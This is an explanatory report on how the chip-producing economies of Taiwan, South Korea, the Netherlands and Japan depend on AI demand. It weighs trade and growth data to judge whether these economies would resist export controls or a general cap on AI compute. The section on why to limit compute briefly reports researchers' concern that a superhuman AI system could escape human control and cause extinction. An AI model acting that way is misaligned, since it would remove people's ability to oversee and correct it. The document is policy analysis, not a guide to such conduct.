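# How chip-producing economies' dependence on AI demand affects the politics of limiting compute

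## What is compute restraint, and what do Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan sell to the AI industry?

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialized chips called AI accelerators, and data centers hold thousands of them. American companies design most accelerators and own most of the data centers, but Taiwan makes the processors and South Korea makes most of the fast memory beside them. The factories in both places use machines from the Netherlands and Japan. Sales to the AI industry now account for a large part of growth in these four economies.

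Compute restraint is any deliberate policy that holds AI compute, or access to it, below what the market would supply. The United States has practised one form of it since October 2022 by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Some researchers who think advanced AI could end in catastrophe want a much broader limit that applies to every buyer. Both kinds of limit affect goods that Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan sell, so these economies may resist, depending a good deal on what each one sells.

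### One accelerator, from design to data center

Nvidia, the American company that leads the accelerator market, designs its chips but owns no factories to make them. Estimates of its lead vary with the measure. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, puts Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at over 80%. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a short summary of sales estimates, puts its share of total AI computing power at over 60%, with most of the rest going to Google and Amazon, which design their own chips.

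Nvidia sends its design to TSMC in Taiwan, the largest foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others). Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC at 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026 and Samsung, its nearest rival, at 6%. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports the research firm TrendForce's estimate for the previous quarter, which is close to Counterpoint's figure for that quarter. These market shares include older and simpler chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors, which AI needs, at around 90%.

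TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines, which use light to project a pattern onto a silicon wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which draw the finest patterns. It also sells older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines to a wider set of customers. Of the machines ASML sold in 2025, 25% went to South Korea, 22% to Taiwan and 12% to the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Chipmakers in China bought the largest share, 33%, for less advanced production.

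Japan's role is spread across several companies with narrow specialties, none as hard to replace as ASML. Tokyo Electron makes coater/developers, machines that coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film before each exposure and develop the film afterwards. It held 91% of that market in 2025, according to the investor research site Envalith. Across all wafer-fabrication equipment, it ranks fourth with a 10% share, according to Morningstar's *Tokyo Electron Ltd*. JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo make the light-sensitive film, and Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco make the bare wafers.

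The processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough, which high-bandwidth memory (HBM) does by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right next to the processor. In the second quarter of 2026, the Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of the HBM market, and the American company Micron had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung has taken share from SK hynix, but their combined share has stayed around 80%. Samsung also uses its own foundry to make the bottom layer of its newest stacks, which connects the memory to the processor, as 박 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*.

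Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one component by mounting them side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring. This step has itself been a bottleneck. TSMC does much of this work too, under the name CoWoS. According to Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026), the company raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month. Finally, manufacturers such as Taiwan's Foxconn and Quanta build the finished accelerators into servers.

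The servers go mostly to American buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers, own over 70% of the world's AI compute. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad.

TSMC and SK hynix earn money when they ship chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron earn most of theirs when chipmakers add or upgrade capacity. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* links ASML's 2025 growth to this kind of investment by foundries and memory makers. A rule that froze chip output at today's level could therefore leave TSMC's sales intact but remove much of chipmakers' reason to buy new machines.

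### Why limit compute?

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute fear that an AI system far more capable than people could escape control and cause human extinction. They want to stop the development of such a system until someone knows how to make it safe. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do before it is trained. They propose limiting computing power, or compute, because AI systems have become more capable as developers have trained them with more of it, and a government can measure it in advance.

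Compute is also easier to govern than the other things AI needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares it with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, so an owner can keep others from using them and an inspector can count them. Large clusters are hard to hide because 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Only a handful of companies can make the chips, so a regulator could monitor production by watching a few factories.

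Accelerators differ so much in speed that counting them requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an H100. The world's stock of AI compute had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

The main weakness of limiting compute is that algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A ceiling meant to keep capability constant would therefore have to drop by two thirds every year, unless governments also restricted research. Their proposal does restrict research, including work on better AI chips and better ways of making them, which is the core business of TSMC, ASML and Tokyo Electron.

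### The forms that restraint can take

Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal as a full draft treaty, so it supplies a worked example of almost every form.

| Form | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | Sales to particular countries or buyers | US rules on AI chips and chipmaking tools for China, from October 2022 |
| Ceiling on training runs | Computation that goes into training one system | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
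| Limit on installed compute | Chips that an owner may hold or run | No cluster above 16 H100-equivalents outside declared, monitored sites (same draft) |
| Limit on chip output | AI chips that factories make each year | Optional annual production limit (same draft) |
| International agreement | A combination of these, with inspections | The draft as a whole |

An export control bans sales to some buyers or requires a license for them, but leaves other sales unrestricted. A general limit applies to all buyers, and a compute cap is a general limit expressed as a number.

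Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small unmonitored cluster could not practically reach the scale the draft bans. That ceiling is low by current standards, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as much computation. At the same speed per chip, 15 million H100s working together would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a minute.

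Still, the draft would restrict chip sales less than that figure suggests. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing AI systems under inspection. Factories could go on making new chips, and the optional output limit would leave room for replacements and "modest expansion". The agreement would also act as an export control, because chip sales would normally get approval only between member countries. The rules on chipmaking equipment are stricter. Any transfer would need the consent of the agreement's executive council, whose first two members would be the United States and China, so ASML could sell a machine to TSMC only if both governments agreed.

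### Redirected sales and lost sales

A producer loses less from an export control if someone else wants the goods. In March 2026 Reuters relayed a Financial Times report, which it could not confirm, that Nvidia had stopped making its H200 chips for China. Nvidia had American licenses to ship small amounts, but its finance chief had recently said that it had made no sales there. According to the report, Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity it had booked at TSMC to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. All About Industries' *Nvidia reportedly halts production of AI chips for China* repeats the explanation of a person familiar with the plans, who pointed to a shortage of the more advanced products. If the report is right, TSMC's factories stayed just as busy even though Nvidia had given up on a market for the time being.

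When Washington first cleared the sales, TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) said that supply was so tight that additional Chinese orders would compete directly with those of existing customers. A control that removes the Chinese orders therefore mostly shortens the wait for other customers.

Suppliers can replace lost Chinese customers only while demand exceeds supply. Counterpoint found that AI demand for advanced manufacturing and packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026, but chip markets have a long history of gluts, and in a glut no one would replace those customers. Some goods are also harder to sell elsewhere. The DUV machines that ASML sells to China go to factories that make older types of chip, and a buyer in Taiwan with full EUV lines has little use for them, so the same American policy can cost ASML a good deal while costing TSMC almost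 nothing.

A general limit also binds the other buyers, so producers can't make up lost sales by turning to them. Total sales can then shrink, by an amount that depends on the form of the limit. A limit on chip output affects sales directly. A ceiling on training runs affects them only indirectly, because most AI compute goes into running finished systems, as Sastry and colleagues point out, and companies might keep buying chips for that.

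### The argument for expecting resistance

The claim that chip-producing economies will stand in the way of compute restraint is easier to test once it is broken into steps:

1. These economies depend on AI demand.
2. Compute restraint would cut that demand.
3. The companies, workers and investors who would lose can organise and influence policy.
4. Their governments can obstruct restraint.

The chip-producing economies contain a constituency (people and organisations with a shared stake and some means of acting on it) that can block or weaken compute restraint.

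A government that can obstruct a limit may choose not to, for instance because it relies on the United States for its defense, is offered compensation, or has come to share the worry about AI. The argument that it will obstruct the limit holds only if lost chip sales outweigh all of these reasons.

Trade figures and national accounts are the best evidence on whether these economies depend on AI demand. A large share of exports, tax revenue or growth coming from AI products would suggest that they do. The case would be weaker if the same factories could fill their capacity with other orders at decent prices. Some switching seems plausible, since high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of ordinary computer memory and TSMC's advanced lines also make phone processors.

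Canceled orders or idle factories after a new control would be strong evidence that restraint cuts demand, as would a proposed cap below what the hyperscalers already plan to buy. Full factories under existing controls are evidence against that claim, at least for export controls. A price increase large enough to make up for lower volume would also count against it. TechInsights thought scarcity might let Nvidia raise prices enough to cover the 25% surcharge on its H200 sales to China.

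Political influence is harder to measure. Relevant evidence includes lobbying records, party platforms, union positions and the number of voters who own chip shares. Sastry and colleagues found chipmakers among the sharpest critics of the American controls, often because they relied on China for supplies. That is some evidence of influence, though criticizing a rule is very different from stopping it. Evidence of conflicting interests within a country would count against such influence, for example electronics makers that have to pay more for memory because AI companies are buying so much of it.

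The claim that these governments would obstruct a limit on compute is stronger if one of them has refused an American request or held out until Washington softened it, and weaker if they have usually complied at a cost to their own companies. The concentration of the supply chain does not settle the question, because it lets the Dutch government frustrate a limit on EUV machines but also makes it the government best placed to enforce one. The harder problem is that no country has yet imposed a general limit on compute. Almost everything these governments have done so far has been a response to export controls, and a government's consent to a rule that left its largest factories full is weak evidence of how it would treat one that might empty them.

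## How much do Taiwan and South Korea depend on AI chip and memory sales?

Both economies depend heavily on AI demand, which has mainly raised output in Taiwan and prices in South Korea. Taiwan ships far more goods than it did a year ago, and its economy has grown at a rate that rich countries almost never reach. South Korea's output has grown more modestly, but its memory chip prices have risen so steeply that the value of its exports doubled in a year. This difference matters for limiting compute because lost output would directly lower growth figures, while a fall in memory prices would mostly reduce profits and tax receipts.

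### Taiwan's growth

In November 2026 Taiwan's statistics agency, the Directorate General of Budget, Accounting and Statistics (DGBAS), raised its forecast for economic growth in 2026 to 13.28%, from 11.05% in August. That would be the highest rate since 1978, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). The economy grew by 8.76% in 2025, so Taiwan would produce about 23% more in 2026 than in 2024. The agency expects growth of 6.51% in 2027.

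In the third quarter of 2026, Taiwan's economy was 14.39% larger than a year earlier, up from October's first estimate of 14.36%. Investment contributed 6.41 percentage points of that growth and net exports (exports minus imports) contributed 4.84, according to *創48年新高！主計總處估今年經濟成長率「破13%」、明年人均GDP破5萬美元* (黃, 2026). That leaves about 3.1 points for household and government spending.

This breakdown makes exports look less important than they are. When TSMC buys a Dutch lithography machine, the purchase adds to investment, but the import subtracts the same amount from net exports. Taiwan's imports of capital equipment rose by 59% in the third quarter. Adding investment and net exports together avoids the problem, and the two account for 11.25 of the 14.39 points, or nearly four fifths. Much of the investment also serves foreign customers. The agency said in August that many buyers had prepaid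 or signed long contracts to reserve capacity, and that Taiwanese suppliers were expanding to meet those orders, according to 卡優新聞網's *全年經濟成長衝11.05％ 上揚力道創39年來最強* (2026).

Four fifths is only a rough guide to the share that comes from AI. It includes phone processors and the products of older industries, whose exports have also picked up. But it leaves out the consumption that AI has encouraged, partly through the stock market. Heavy share trading raised the revenue of Taiwan's securities firms by 77% in the third quarter. DGBAS attributes the strong growth of 2026 mainly to AI, and the uneven growth across industries fits that explanation. Manufacturing grew by 21.4% in the third quarter, construction by 4.3%, and hotels and restaurants by 1.5%.

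Exports are also very large relative to Taiwan's economy, at about 85% of forecast GDP in 2026. DGBAS forecasts goods exports of $938.6 billion and GDP of $46,767 per person, or roughly $1.1 trillion for a population of about 23 million. Taiwan doesn't keep all of the export revenue, because its manufacturers have to pay for imported parts, such as the Korean memory in Taiwanese servers.

The 2027 forecasts in 卡優新聞網's *經濟成長率大幅上調 今年破13％明年6.51％* (2026) imply goods imports of about $702 billion in 2026. Subtracting these from exports leaves a surplus of $237 billion, a little over a fifth of GDP. The surplus understates the income Taiwan earns from exports, because some of the imports are fuel, food and machinery for its own use. That income lies between the surplus and total exports.

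### South Korea's exports

South Korea exported a record $121.64 billion of goods in November 2026, up 100.2% from a year earlier. Chip exports rose 264.9% to $62.98 billion, or 51.8% of the total, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. These figures imply that chips accounted for about three-quarters of the increase in exports, or $45.7 billion of $60.9 billion.

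| Billions of dollars | November 2025 | November 2026 | Increase | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 17.26 | 62.98 | 45.72 | 75.1% |
| Computers | 1.40 | 7.13 | 5.73 | 9.4% |
| Everything else | 42.10 | 51.53 | 9.43 | 15.5% |
| Total | 60.76 | 121.64 | 60.88 | 100% |

Chips accounted for three quarters of the increase. The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026) gives slightly different growth figures for the same month, but they yield the same share. Computer exports also grew largely because of AI, since data centers bought more solid-state drives, which Korean customs statistics count as computer equipment. Together, chips and computers accounted for about 85% of the increase.

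November was an exceptional month, but a longer comparison gives a similar result. The Bank of Korea, the central bank, found that four memory-related products, including HBM and ordinary working memory (DRAM), accounted for about 77% of the increase in exports between 2023 and the year to June 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026).

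Korean trade has only recently come to depend this much on chips. They made up 26.1% of manufacturing exports in 2025, according to *AI가 바꾼 반도체 지도…韓 반도체 수출도 중국서 대만으로 이동* (박, 2026). In the first ten months of 2026 they made up about 43% of all exports, and in November more than half. Because the share doubled so quickly, it could also shrink quickly. If chip prices had been half as high in November and everything else the same, chips would have earned about $31.5 billion and made up 35% of exports. That is still well above the 2025 share, so part of the increase would remain after a severe fall in prices.

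Chip sales are an imprecise measure of dependence on AI because they include memory for phones, laptops and cars, and exclude the Korean transformers, cables and copper whose sales have risen with data center construction. Even laptop memory now earns more because of AI. 박 (2026) explains in *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* that manufacturers have shifted capacity to HBM and other high-value products, which leaves less for ordinary DRAM and pushes up its price. A limit on AI compute could free capacity for ordinary memory and lower its price, so that Samsung and SK hynix would earn less even from customers that have nothing to do with AI.

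### Higher prices or more chips?

Rising prices drove much of the growth in Korean exports, according to Kang Kam-chan, the deputy minister for trade and investment, quoted in The Straits Times' *South Korea's exports top US$1 trillion for first time on chip boom* (2026). The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose 13%, from $45 in July 2026 to $51 in November. But the price of a common type of flash memory, which stores data in solid-state drives, fell from $30.60 to $28.20 between October and November.

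These few months cover only the end of a much larger rise. Korean chip exports earned 3.65 times as much in November 2026 as a year earlier. If Korea shipped 20% more chips, for example, the average price would have roughly tripled. Some of that increase could come from a shift toward more expensive products, which raises the average even if no single product costs more.

Real GDP provides a rough check on how much of the growth in exports comes from higher prices, because it leaves out price changes. South Korea's trade ministry expects the dollar value of exports to grow by about 65% in 2026, while the Bank of Korea expects real GDP to grow by 3.9%. The economy would probably grow much faster than that if Korea were shipping 65% more goods.

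Higher volumes play a larger part in Taiwan. DGBAS expects the volume of Taiwan's exports of goods and services to grow by 24% in 2026, while the dollar value of its goods exports is forecast to grow by about 47%. The first figure includes services and exchange rates affect the second, but they suggest that higher volume accounts for around half of the increase in value. Shortages of memory and of the boards that connect chips to a circuit have raised prices in Taiwan too.

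A country's terms of trade improve when its export prices rise faster than its import prices, which lets it buy more from abroad without producing more. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, found that the AI boom has had sizeable effects on terms of trade, which differ across countries. South Korea's gain has been very large. Its real growth of 3.9% is far below Taiwan's 13.28%, but its income has grown much faster than its output.

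The Bank of Korea estimates that the chip boom will generate 576 trillion won of value added beyond the normal amount, about a quarter of the value added by all Korean companies (홍, 2026, *역대급 반도체 호황이 만든 576조원⋯기업 '쏠림'·가계 '찔끔'*). The government receives 31% of the windfall, about 179 trillion won, and companies keep more than half. Samsung and SK hynix accounted for 81% of the increase in listed companies' operating profit in the first three quarters of 2026 (홍, 2026, *반도체 '집중형 호황'⋯삼전닉스 매출 3배 뛸 때 고용 6% 늘었다*), so anyone who owns a broad Korean share fund has a stake in memory prices.

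Income that depends on high chip prices can disappear without any factory closing. A memory plant costs about as much to run when its chips sell for $25 as when they sell for $51. If prices fell by half, the plant might keep producing as before, and real GDP would fall little at first, but the company's profit would shrink and so would the tax it pays. The finance ministry would probably notice the loss before most factory workers did.

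### How much of the value stays in South Korea?

South Korea imported $9.31 billion worth of chips in the first 20 days of November and exported $38.47 billion, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports more than double in 1st 20 days of November* (2026). Some of the imports go into Korean phones and cars, so subtracting them all from chip exports would understate what the chip industry earns. The industry's own accounts are a better guide. In 2024 it produced goods worth 210.8 trillion won, of which 125.3 trillion won (59%) was value added, the part left after paying for materials, components and outside services. That share is high for manufacturing and has probably risen since, because chip prices have gone up much faster than the cost of most inputs.

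Export figures therefore overstate what South Korea earns from chips, though by less than they would for an industry that mainly assembles imported parts. They are more misleading about how far the benefits spread. Every 100 won of AI-related exports creates 18.2 won of value added at other Korean businesses that supply the exporters, compared with an average of 34 won for the country's five main export industries. The chip industry has also come to rely more on foreign suppliers. The Korean-made share of the materials and components it uses fell from 54.5% in 2020 to 40.8% in 2024.

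Growth figures measure dependence better than export figures because they account for imports. *Korea's chip-driven growth faces risks from potential US data center curbs* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Bank of Korea estimated chips would supply roughly half of the country's economic growth in 2026. The Bank has since raised its growth forecast from 3.3% to 3.9%. If chips still supply half, they add about two percentage points, and the rest of the economy, which is growing slowly, adds about two more.

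Investment is more exposed than that split suggests. The information technology sector accounts for 46% of Korean manufacturers' equipment spending, so a fall in chip profits would make it harder to replace lost exports with investment at home, at least until other industries had reason to expand. The chipmakers would have savings to draw on, since the Bank expects companies to save 81% of their share of the windfall this year, but they might not spend those savings on new factories while demand was falling.

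### Where Korean memory ends up

Customs statistics record a shipment's first destination, which may be far from the final customer. A November 2026 Bank of Korea report examined how this affects the picture of South Korea's AI-related exports, whose destinations have become more varied since 2023. In the year to June 2026, China's share fell to 26.8% from 33.3%, while Taiwan's rose to 14.8% from 8% and the United States' to 15.8% from 9.8%. The report nevertheless found that South Korea had become more dependent on American technology companies, according to Im (2026), in *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens*.

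Much of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that South Korea ships to Taiwan for packaging ends up in American data centers. Korean customs records only the shipment to Taiwan, so a sale that depends on Microsoft's or Amazon's spending appears as an export to Taiwan. Taiwan's share of Korea's memory chip exports rose from 6.6% in 2022 to 28.6% in 2025.

SK hynix shows how much export destinations can differ from sources of revenue. Over the past year, 50% of the memory exported from its two Korean production sites, Icheon and Cheongju, went to Taiwan, and 41% went to China and Hong Kong. The United States and the rest of the world together received the remaining 9%, yet the United States supplied 69% of the company's revenue in 2025.

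The two sets of figures cover somewhat different periods, and the revenue figure covers the whole company, which also makes memory in China. But these differences seem too small to explain such a wide gap. Even if American customers had paid for everything that went to Taiwan, those shipments would account for only 50 of the 69 percentage points. Some of the memory that SK hynix ships to China probably also ends up in products for American companies.

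Korea's exports to China reached $30.62 billion in November, more than the $26.22 billion that went to the United States. If part of the trade with China serves American customers, an export control aimed at Chinese buyers would cost Korea less than the customs figures suggest. A general limit on compute that reduced data center construction in the United States would cost Korea more than they suggest. Direct shipments to the United States make up less than a sixth of Korea's AI-related exports, but the limit would also reduce orders that now pass through Taiwan and China.

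### What would a fall in AI demand do to growth?

In October 2026, Ahn Do-geol, a member of South Korea's National Assembly, asked the Bank of Korea what would happen if large American technology companies slowed their AI investment in 2027. The bank estimated that chip exports would be $50 billion to $100 billion lower than it had forecast and economic growth about 0.4 percentage points lower, according to 中新经纬's *韩国央行紧急警告* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The scenario assumes that chip prices fall by 10%.

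A government that looked only at the 0.4-point loss of growth would greatly underestimate how much income South Korea stood to lose. The country's economy is about $1.88 trillion, so a loss of $50 billion to $100 billion is 2.7% to 5.3% of GDP. Not all of that would be Korean income, since the chipmakers would also buy fewer imported materials. But a fall in price saves them almost nothing on materials, so most of the loss from lower prices would come out of profits and taxes.

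The second estimate, from November, assumes a worse case in which AI investment slows, borrowing becomes harder, and Chinese memory makers expand production at the same time. The Bank considers the current boom unusually exposed to such a combination because AI companies are building data centers for demand they expect, often with complicated financing. If services earn less than investors hoped, or lenders become cautious, orders for memory could fall quickly. In that case, memory prices would be 15% below the Bank's main forecast in 2027 and 51% below it in 2028, according to 홍 (2026), in *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러"*.

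Growth would then be 3.4% in 2027 instead of the expected 4.1%, and 2.1% in 2028 instead of 3.0%. Together, these shortfalls would leave the economy about 1.5% smaller in 2028 than in the main forecast. Exports would still exceed $1 trillion in 2027 and remain around $900 billion in 2028. The slowdown would be painful, especially for companies and the public budget, but it would not be a recession.

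Baseline forecasts for South Korea's growth in 2027 differ by more than the Bank of Korea's combined shock would reduce growth. Barclays expects 3.4%, the same as the Bank's result under that shock, and Nomura expects 2.9% (Lee, 2026, *Global banks split on Korea's 2027 growth outlook*). They disagree partly about how much of the chip industry's income will reach households and other businesses, so their lower forecasts do not imply that they expect AI demand to fall. The Bank itself forecast 2.9% until late November, when it raised its forecast to 4.1%, its largest upward revision since it began making next-year forecasts in 2008 (Lee, 2026, *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%*). Kang, the trade official, expects AI demand to hold up through the third quarter of 2027 but thinks lower chip and oil prices could still bring exports below their 2026 level.

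Taiwan probably has more output to lose. Without the contributions from investment and net exports, its third-quarter growth would have been about 3% instead of 14%. That figure only subtracts those contributions. A real fall in AI demand could also reduce consumption, as share prices and bonuses fell, and imports of chipmaking machinery, which would partly offset the loss of GDP. The agency's forecasts show how hard the effect is to predict. It raised its forecast for fourth-quarter growth from 5.37% in August to 10.42% by November. An error of similar size in the other direction would remove most of the growth it forecasts for 2027.

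Taiwan's statistics agency, DGBAS, already counts limits on AI among the risks to its forecast. In August it listed a change in American cloud companies' investment plans. In November it added wider American export controls on AI and stricter regulation, including by local governments facing opposition to new data centers. It warned that such rules could raise costs and delay projects.

None of these scenarios includes a lasting compute cap. The Bank of Korea expects AI to keep spreading through the economy even if investment slows for a while, and expects the resulting demand for memory to soften the shock. A cap that limited AI compute for many years would remove some of that demand. South Korea could then lose more than the Bank estimates, particularly after 2028, when the memory market might otherwise be recovering from a normal slump.

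## How much do the Netherlands and Japan depend on AI-driven sales of chipmaking equipment?

The Dutch and Japanese economies depend much less on AI demand than those of Taiwan and South Korea do. ASML's sales will grow by more than a third in 2026, but the whole Dutch chip industry employs fewer than one Dutch worker in 200, and chipmaking equipment made up only about 4% of Japan's exports in 2024. But the equipment makers themselves are very exposed, because most of their orders depend on chipmakers continuing to add capacity.

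### ASML's sales and orders

ASML's sales rose by more than half in the third quarter of 2026, to €11.66 billion, and its profit nearly doubled to €4.96 billion, according to trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026). ASML expects full-year sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, according to 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026), up from €32.7 billion in 2025. In January it had expected €34 billion to €39 billion, according to GPS Daily's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits eyes bright AI future*.

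Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that ASML's planned supply will not fully meet AI-driven demand in 2027 and 2028. By July, orders for its standard EUV machines filled nearly all of its 2027 capacity, according to ASML's *Transcript Investor Call* (2026). The company shipped 44 of these machines in 2025 and expects to ship about 65 in 2026. It plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027, to roughly 85 machines, and is considering another 30% increase for 2028, to roughly 110.

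Some customers have asked about machines for 2029 and 2030. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, wants to assess total demand before accepting such orders, so that the company doesn't commit capacity that other customers will need. A long order book protects ASML from a brief dip in AI spending, but less so from a lasting limit on compute, because chipmakers could postpone or cancel orders, both of which ASML lists among its risks.

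ASML classifies its sales by type of chip, so the AI share is hard to isolate. In 2026, it expects sales of its machines to grow by over 75% to memory makers and by over 25% to foundries that make advanced processors. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, linked the foundries' expansion to demand for AI accelerators and other chips that AI products need. Memory makers are building factories in response to high prices.

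### AI and China pull in different directions

EUV sales are a rough proxy for AI demand at ASML, because advanced processors and memory need these machines and Chinese chipmakers cannot buy them. The sales figures include machines used to make phone processors, and they leave out the DUV machines that AI chips need for many of their layers. Still, ASML's accounts and its 2026 forecasts show a clear change of direction.

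| | China's share of machine sales | EUV's share of machine sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 29% | 42% |
| 2024 | 41% | 38% |
| 2025 | 33% | 47% |
| 2026 (expected) | about 20% of all sales, including service | just over 50% |

China's share peaked well above these annual averages. It was 47% in the third quarter of 2024 and still 42% a year later, according to ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China*. ASML explained that it had underserved Chinese customers before 2022 and then worked through their backlog of orders, according to heise's *Lithography systems*.

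In October 2025 ASML predicted that its China sales would fall significantly in 2026. China's share of sales did fall, but mostly because sales elsewhere grew. Its 20% share of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026 sales is about €9 billion, while its one-third share of 2025 machine sales was about €8 billion, excluding service. In July ASML said the Chinese market was moving in step with the rest of its business, with the extra demand coming mainly from makers of processors for Chinese customers. Fouquet expects new Chinese factories to support demand in 2027 and beyond (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

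Losing all €9 billion would hurt ASML, but the company expects to add more than that, roughly €12 billion, to its sales in 2026. It might also find other buyers for some of the DUV machines. It plans to make 30% more of its most advanced DUV machines in 2027, partly because memory makers outside China want more of them.

### The weight of ASML in the Dutch economy

The Dutch chip industry's turnover rose from €21 billion in 2019 to €46 billion in 2025, and its workforce grew from 23,000 to more than 43,000, according to provisional estimates by CBS, the national statistics office (DutchNews.nl, 2026). ASML employs around 20,000 of those people, but its employment does not closely follow its sales. In January 2026 it announced about 1,700 job cuts in the Netherlands and the United States, mostly in leadership roles, while forecasting another year of growth.

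The Dutch chip industry has more than 300 companies, according to Holland High Tech's *CBS analyses the chip industry* (2026). Some supply ASML, including VDL, which builds large parts of ASML's machines. Two others, ASM International and BESI, sell their own equipment. ASM International's machines deposit extremely thin layers of material on wafers, and BESI's bond chips together in advanced packaging. Orders at both companies recovered toward the end of 2025, according to the bank ING.

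The industry's turnover of €46 billion equals a little under 4% of Dutch GDP (roughly €1.2 trillion), but its contribution to GDP is smaller. Turnover includes the value of imported components, such as the German optics in every ASML machine. It can also count the same part twice, once when a Dutch supplier sells it to ASML and again when ASML sells the finished machine.

Exports give a similar picture. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch 2025 exports to China and the US fell* (2026) puts Dutch goods exports at €655 billion in 2025, so ASML's worldwide sales would equal 5% of the total even if they all counted as Dutch exports. IO+'s *Dutch industry grows thanks to AI and chips despite wars* puts the Eindhoven region's share of Dutch exports at more than 12%. The region is home to ASML and the chipmaker NXP, but 12% of €655 billion would be €79 billion, far more than the turnover of the country's entire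 chip industry. The 12% figure might be right for a narrower total that excludes re-exports, which are goods that pass through the Netherlands with little processing.

ASML matters more to Dutch growth than to the size of the Dutch economy. It expects its sales to rise by €12 billion in 2026, which equals about 1% of Dutch GDP. If half of that were Dutch value added, it would contribute half a percentage point to growth, a large amount for an economy that grew by 1.6% in 2025. Exports of all kinds contributed 0.9 percentage points to growth in 2025, and CBS's *Exports account for over half of economic growth* lists machinery as a main source, alongside food and agricultural products.

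Dutch dependence is easiest to see in manufacturing. *Zorgwekkend dat onze economie zo sterk afhankelijk is van ASML* ("Worrying that our economy depends so heavily on ASML"), an opinion column in Wynia's Week, cites CBS figures for June 2026. Machinery output was 26.2% higher than a year earlier, while output fell in all seven of the other large industries compared. One month of data is weak evidence, and machinery includes much more than chip equipment, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Dutch industry would look weak without ASML.

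Despite the AI boom, Dutch GDP grew by only 0.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and exports subtracted from growth, according to CBS's *Dutch economy grows by 0.1 percent in Q1 2026*. ASML may have contributed to that weakness, since its sales were almost €1 billion lower than in the previous quarter, a drop equal to about 0.3% of a quarter's GDP. In its *2026 Spring Projections* (2026), the Dutch central bank (DNB) expected growth to slow significantly over the year because of the war in the Middle East and high energy prices. A Dutch government worried about growth therefore has to consider more than chips, whereas AI demand accounts for most of Taiwan's growth.

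### Japan's equipment makers

Japan has more equipment companies than the Netherlands, but its economy is also much larger. Tokyo Electron is the biggest of these companies, with about 20,000 employees worldwide. The other four are leaders in narrower markets.

| Company | Main products | Sales in the 2024 business year (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | Machines that coat, etch, clean and deposit layers on wafers | 2,432 |
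| Advantest | Testers for finished chips, including accelerators and HBM | 780 |
| Screen | Wafer-cleaning machines | 625 |
| Disco | Machines that grind wafers thin and cut them into chips | 393 |
| Lasertec | Machines that inspect the patterned masks used in EUV lithography | 251 |

These fiscal years ended in March 2025, or June 2025 for Lasertec. Advantest gained most clearly from AI, with sales up 60% in a year, because accelerators and stacked memory take longer to test than simpler chips. Disco also benefits directly, because memory makers have to thin each chip before stacking it.

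Together the five companies sold almost ¥4.5 trillion of goods and services, equal to about 0.7% of Japan's GDP. Exports of chipmaking equipment by all companies in Japan were also worth about ¥4.5 trillion in 2024, out of total exports of ¥107 trillion. Car exports were worth about four times as much. Even if equipment exports had since doubled and other exports had stayed the same, equipment would make up only 8% of the total, compared with chips' 52% share of South Korea's exports in November 2026.

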